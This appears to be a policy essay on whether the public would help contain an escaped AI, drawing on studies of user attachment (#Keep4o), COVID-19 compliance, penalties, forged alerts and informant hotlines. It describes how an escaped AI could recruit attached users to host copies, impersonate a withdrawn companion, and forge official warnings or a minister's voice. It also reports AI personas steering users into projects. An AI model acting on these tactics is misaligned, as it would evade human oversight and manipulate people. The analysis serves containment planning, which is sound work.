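Some people might protect an AI because they care about it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Lai also found that being denied a choice helped turn private grief into a protest about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so protest from a small group can be enough to change a company's decision.

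In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Despite the protests, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. It could do so because it held the weights. If the protesters had held a copy, some would presumably have kept it running. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that users' attachment to a model is itself a safety concern when it leads them to oppose its withdrawal.

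Many more people may be forming such bonds. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives.

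These figures don't show how many people would hide an AI from the police. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people were most likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality, and about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. But a tiny fraction could be enough. In a country with 10 million people in this age group, if 3.3 million have used an AI companion and one in 10,000 of those would protect it, there would be 330 helpers. They would be loyal to their own companion and might not care about an unfamiliar AI, but an escaped AI could pretend to be that companion or promise to bring back one that a company had withdrawn.

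Some users already do unpaid work for AI personas. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes searching through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts that seemed to belong to such users. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes users posting text that the AI had mostly written and copying replies between accounts so that two AIs could talk. In about 30% of cases, the persona began to organise a project. Lopez looked for extreme cases, so the figure does not apply to ordinary users. Copying text is also much easier than hosting a model.

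### Objections on principle

Other people might refuse to cooperate because they think the authorities are wrong. Someone who believes that an AI can suffer may see deleting it as killing and hiding a copy as sheltering a refugee. Calling this belief foolish would probably not change it, and nobody can currently prove it false. A government could instead promise to keep one sealed copy of the weights, so that containing the AI would not mean destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic made a similar commitment to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. A sealed copy adds some risk of theft, but the developer will often have a copy anyway.

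People who distrust the authorities may have no sympathy for the AI. They may suspect that the government invented the emergency to censor its critics, or that a company wants to cripple its open-weight competitors. Officials can increase this distrust by breaking their own rules. In May 2020 the British public learned that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled across England during lockdown. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, found that confidence in the government then fell sharply in England but not in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments.

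### The rules people kept in the pandemic

The best evidence on whether whole populations follow emergency rules comes from COVID-19. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) combined 37 surveys from March 2020 to January 2021. Only 42.5% of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully, and 18% said they had requested a test, but 79% said they would share the names of their close contacts if asked. People in financial hardship and people with a dependent child at home were less likely to comply. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones may be lower.

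*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) examined surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. Adherence stayed largely stable, so people did not tire of every rule. They reported wearing masks more as the months passed but keeping their distance from others less, though this decline was small on average. Masks take little effort and become a habit, whereas staying away from friends gets harder the longer it lasts.

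Most people lose nothing by refusing to help an escaped AI, just as most lost nothing by wearing a mask during the COVID-19 pandemic. Handing over a computer for a technician to erase, or going without the internet for two weeks, is more like having to isolate. A government should expect much lower compliance with those requests, particularly from people who need the computer to earn a living. It could lend them a replacement, much as Britain began paying £500 to some low-paid workers who had to isolate. It should also impose the most disruptive measures early and keep them short.

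The pandemic comparison is too hopeful in one respect. Partial compliance still saved lives during the pandemic, but it would not end an emergency that one hidden copy of the AI could restart.

### Warnings, penalties and amnesties

Barnett and colleagues suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AIs. These campaigns would have to name specific actions, since a courier who accepts a parcel does not think of it as cooperating with an AI. For example, "Don't accept money to keep a stranger's computer in your home" is more useful than "Don't help the AI".

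Penalties could deter people who know what they are doing. Suppose someone receives $300 a month to host a copy and risks a $20,000 fine. If the chance of being caught is 1% a month, the expected fine is $200 a month, less than the payment. At 5%, it is $1,000, and hosting loses money on average. Someone who acts from love or principle may not make this calculation, and someone who doesn't know about the AI can't.

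Krook proposes making hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a court could punish them without proving criminal intent. This would encourage people to ask who is hiring them. But it would also give anyone who discovers they have helped an AI a strong reason to keep quiet and delete messages that investigators badly need.

An amnesty would reduce that problem. For example, anyone who reported a copy within three days of discovering it could avoid prosecution and get a clean computer in exchange. The government should be careful about paying more than the computer is worth, because people could then install copies just to report them. The government would also need a reporting line that could quickly take evidence, such as the address the AI used, and connect the caller to someone who could act on it.

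Social disapproval costs the state little, and it can influence people whom fines do not. But neighbours who can spot a party during a lockdown can't see what a computer in a bedroom is doing. Ridicule could also push users who are attached to an AI into closed groups, where it could recruit more easily. Friends who take the attachment seriously may be more likely to persuade someone to give up a copy.

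### How to tell whether a warning is real

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Attackers might also forge an alert. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder estimated that four portable transmitters could send a fake presidential alert to about 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium.

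An escaped AI would have reason to forge official warnings, to make people disconnect the systems protecting them, and all-clear messages, to make them reconnect too early. It could imitate a minister's voice and answer worried people's questions one by one. Telling citizens to use their judgement would not be enough, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could rarely recognise false claims.

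Digital signatures would let a phone check that an alert came from the emergency agency, as long as nobody had stolen the agency's key. People also need a check that doesn't depend on their phone, so a government could announce in advance that it will confirm any serious warning on broadcast radio and at places such as post offices and fire stations, where residents can ask someone they know. Independent experts could examine the technical evidence and say publicly whether it supports the warning, which might reassure people who distrust the government.

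The instructions in a warning matter as much as the channel used to send it. Refusing paid work from a stranger does little harm if the warning is false, so people can follow that advice at once. They should wait for confirmation before installing software, moving money or disconnecting medical equipment.

### What mass informing would cost

Reporting lines would collect many false accusations. Suppose that in one month, in a population of 100 million, one person in 1,000 wrongly reports somebody and half of the 1,000 real helpers are also reported. Investigators would receive 100,000 false reports and 500 correct ones. Checking them at two hours each would keep more than 1,200 people busy for the month, and 99.5% of the reports would be about innocent people.

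Suspicion would fall unevenly. A teenager who runs a powerful computer all night, or a foreign student who receives many parcels, would attract more reports than a respected accountant who had a copy of the AI at home. Some people would use the hotline against a former partner or a business rival. Others might stop talking about their AI companion, even to a therapist.

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers, more than one for every 90 people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared East German counties and found that those with more informers had lower trust and lower election turnout long after the Stasi had gone. A temporary hotline in a democracy is much milder, but informing on the Stasi's scale would erode the trust in official warnings that containment depends on.

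Democracies have sometimes been quick to reject programmes that enlist the public to report suspicious activity. In 2002 the Bush administration planned Operation TIPS, which would have had workers such as utility staff and lorry drivers report suspicious activity they noticed on the job. Congress banned the programme that year, even though the attacks of September 2001 were still recent.

Under a narrower system, the public could be asked to report machines, messages and job offers instead of neighbours who seem odd. A report that an unknown program is using a school's graphics processors gives a technician something to check without accusing anyone. The law could require a judge's approval before police search a home, and require unconfirmed reports to be deleted after a few weeks. These limits would let some helpers escape notice, but with 1,000 of them in the country, some would probably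 do so under the harsher system too.
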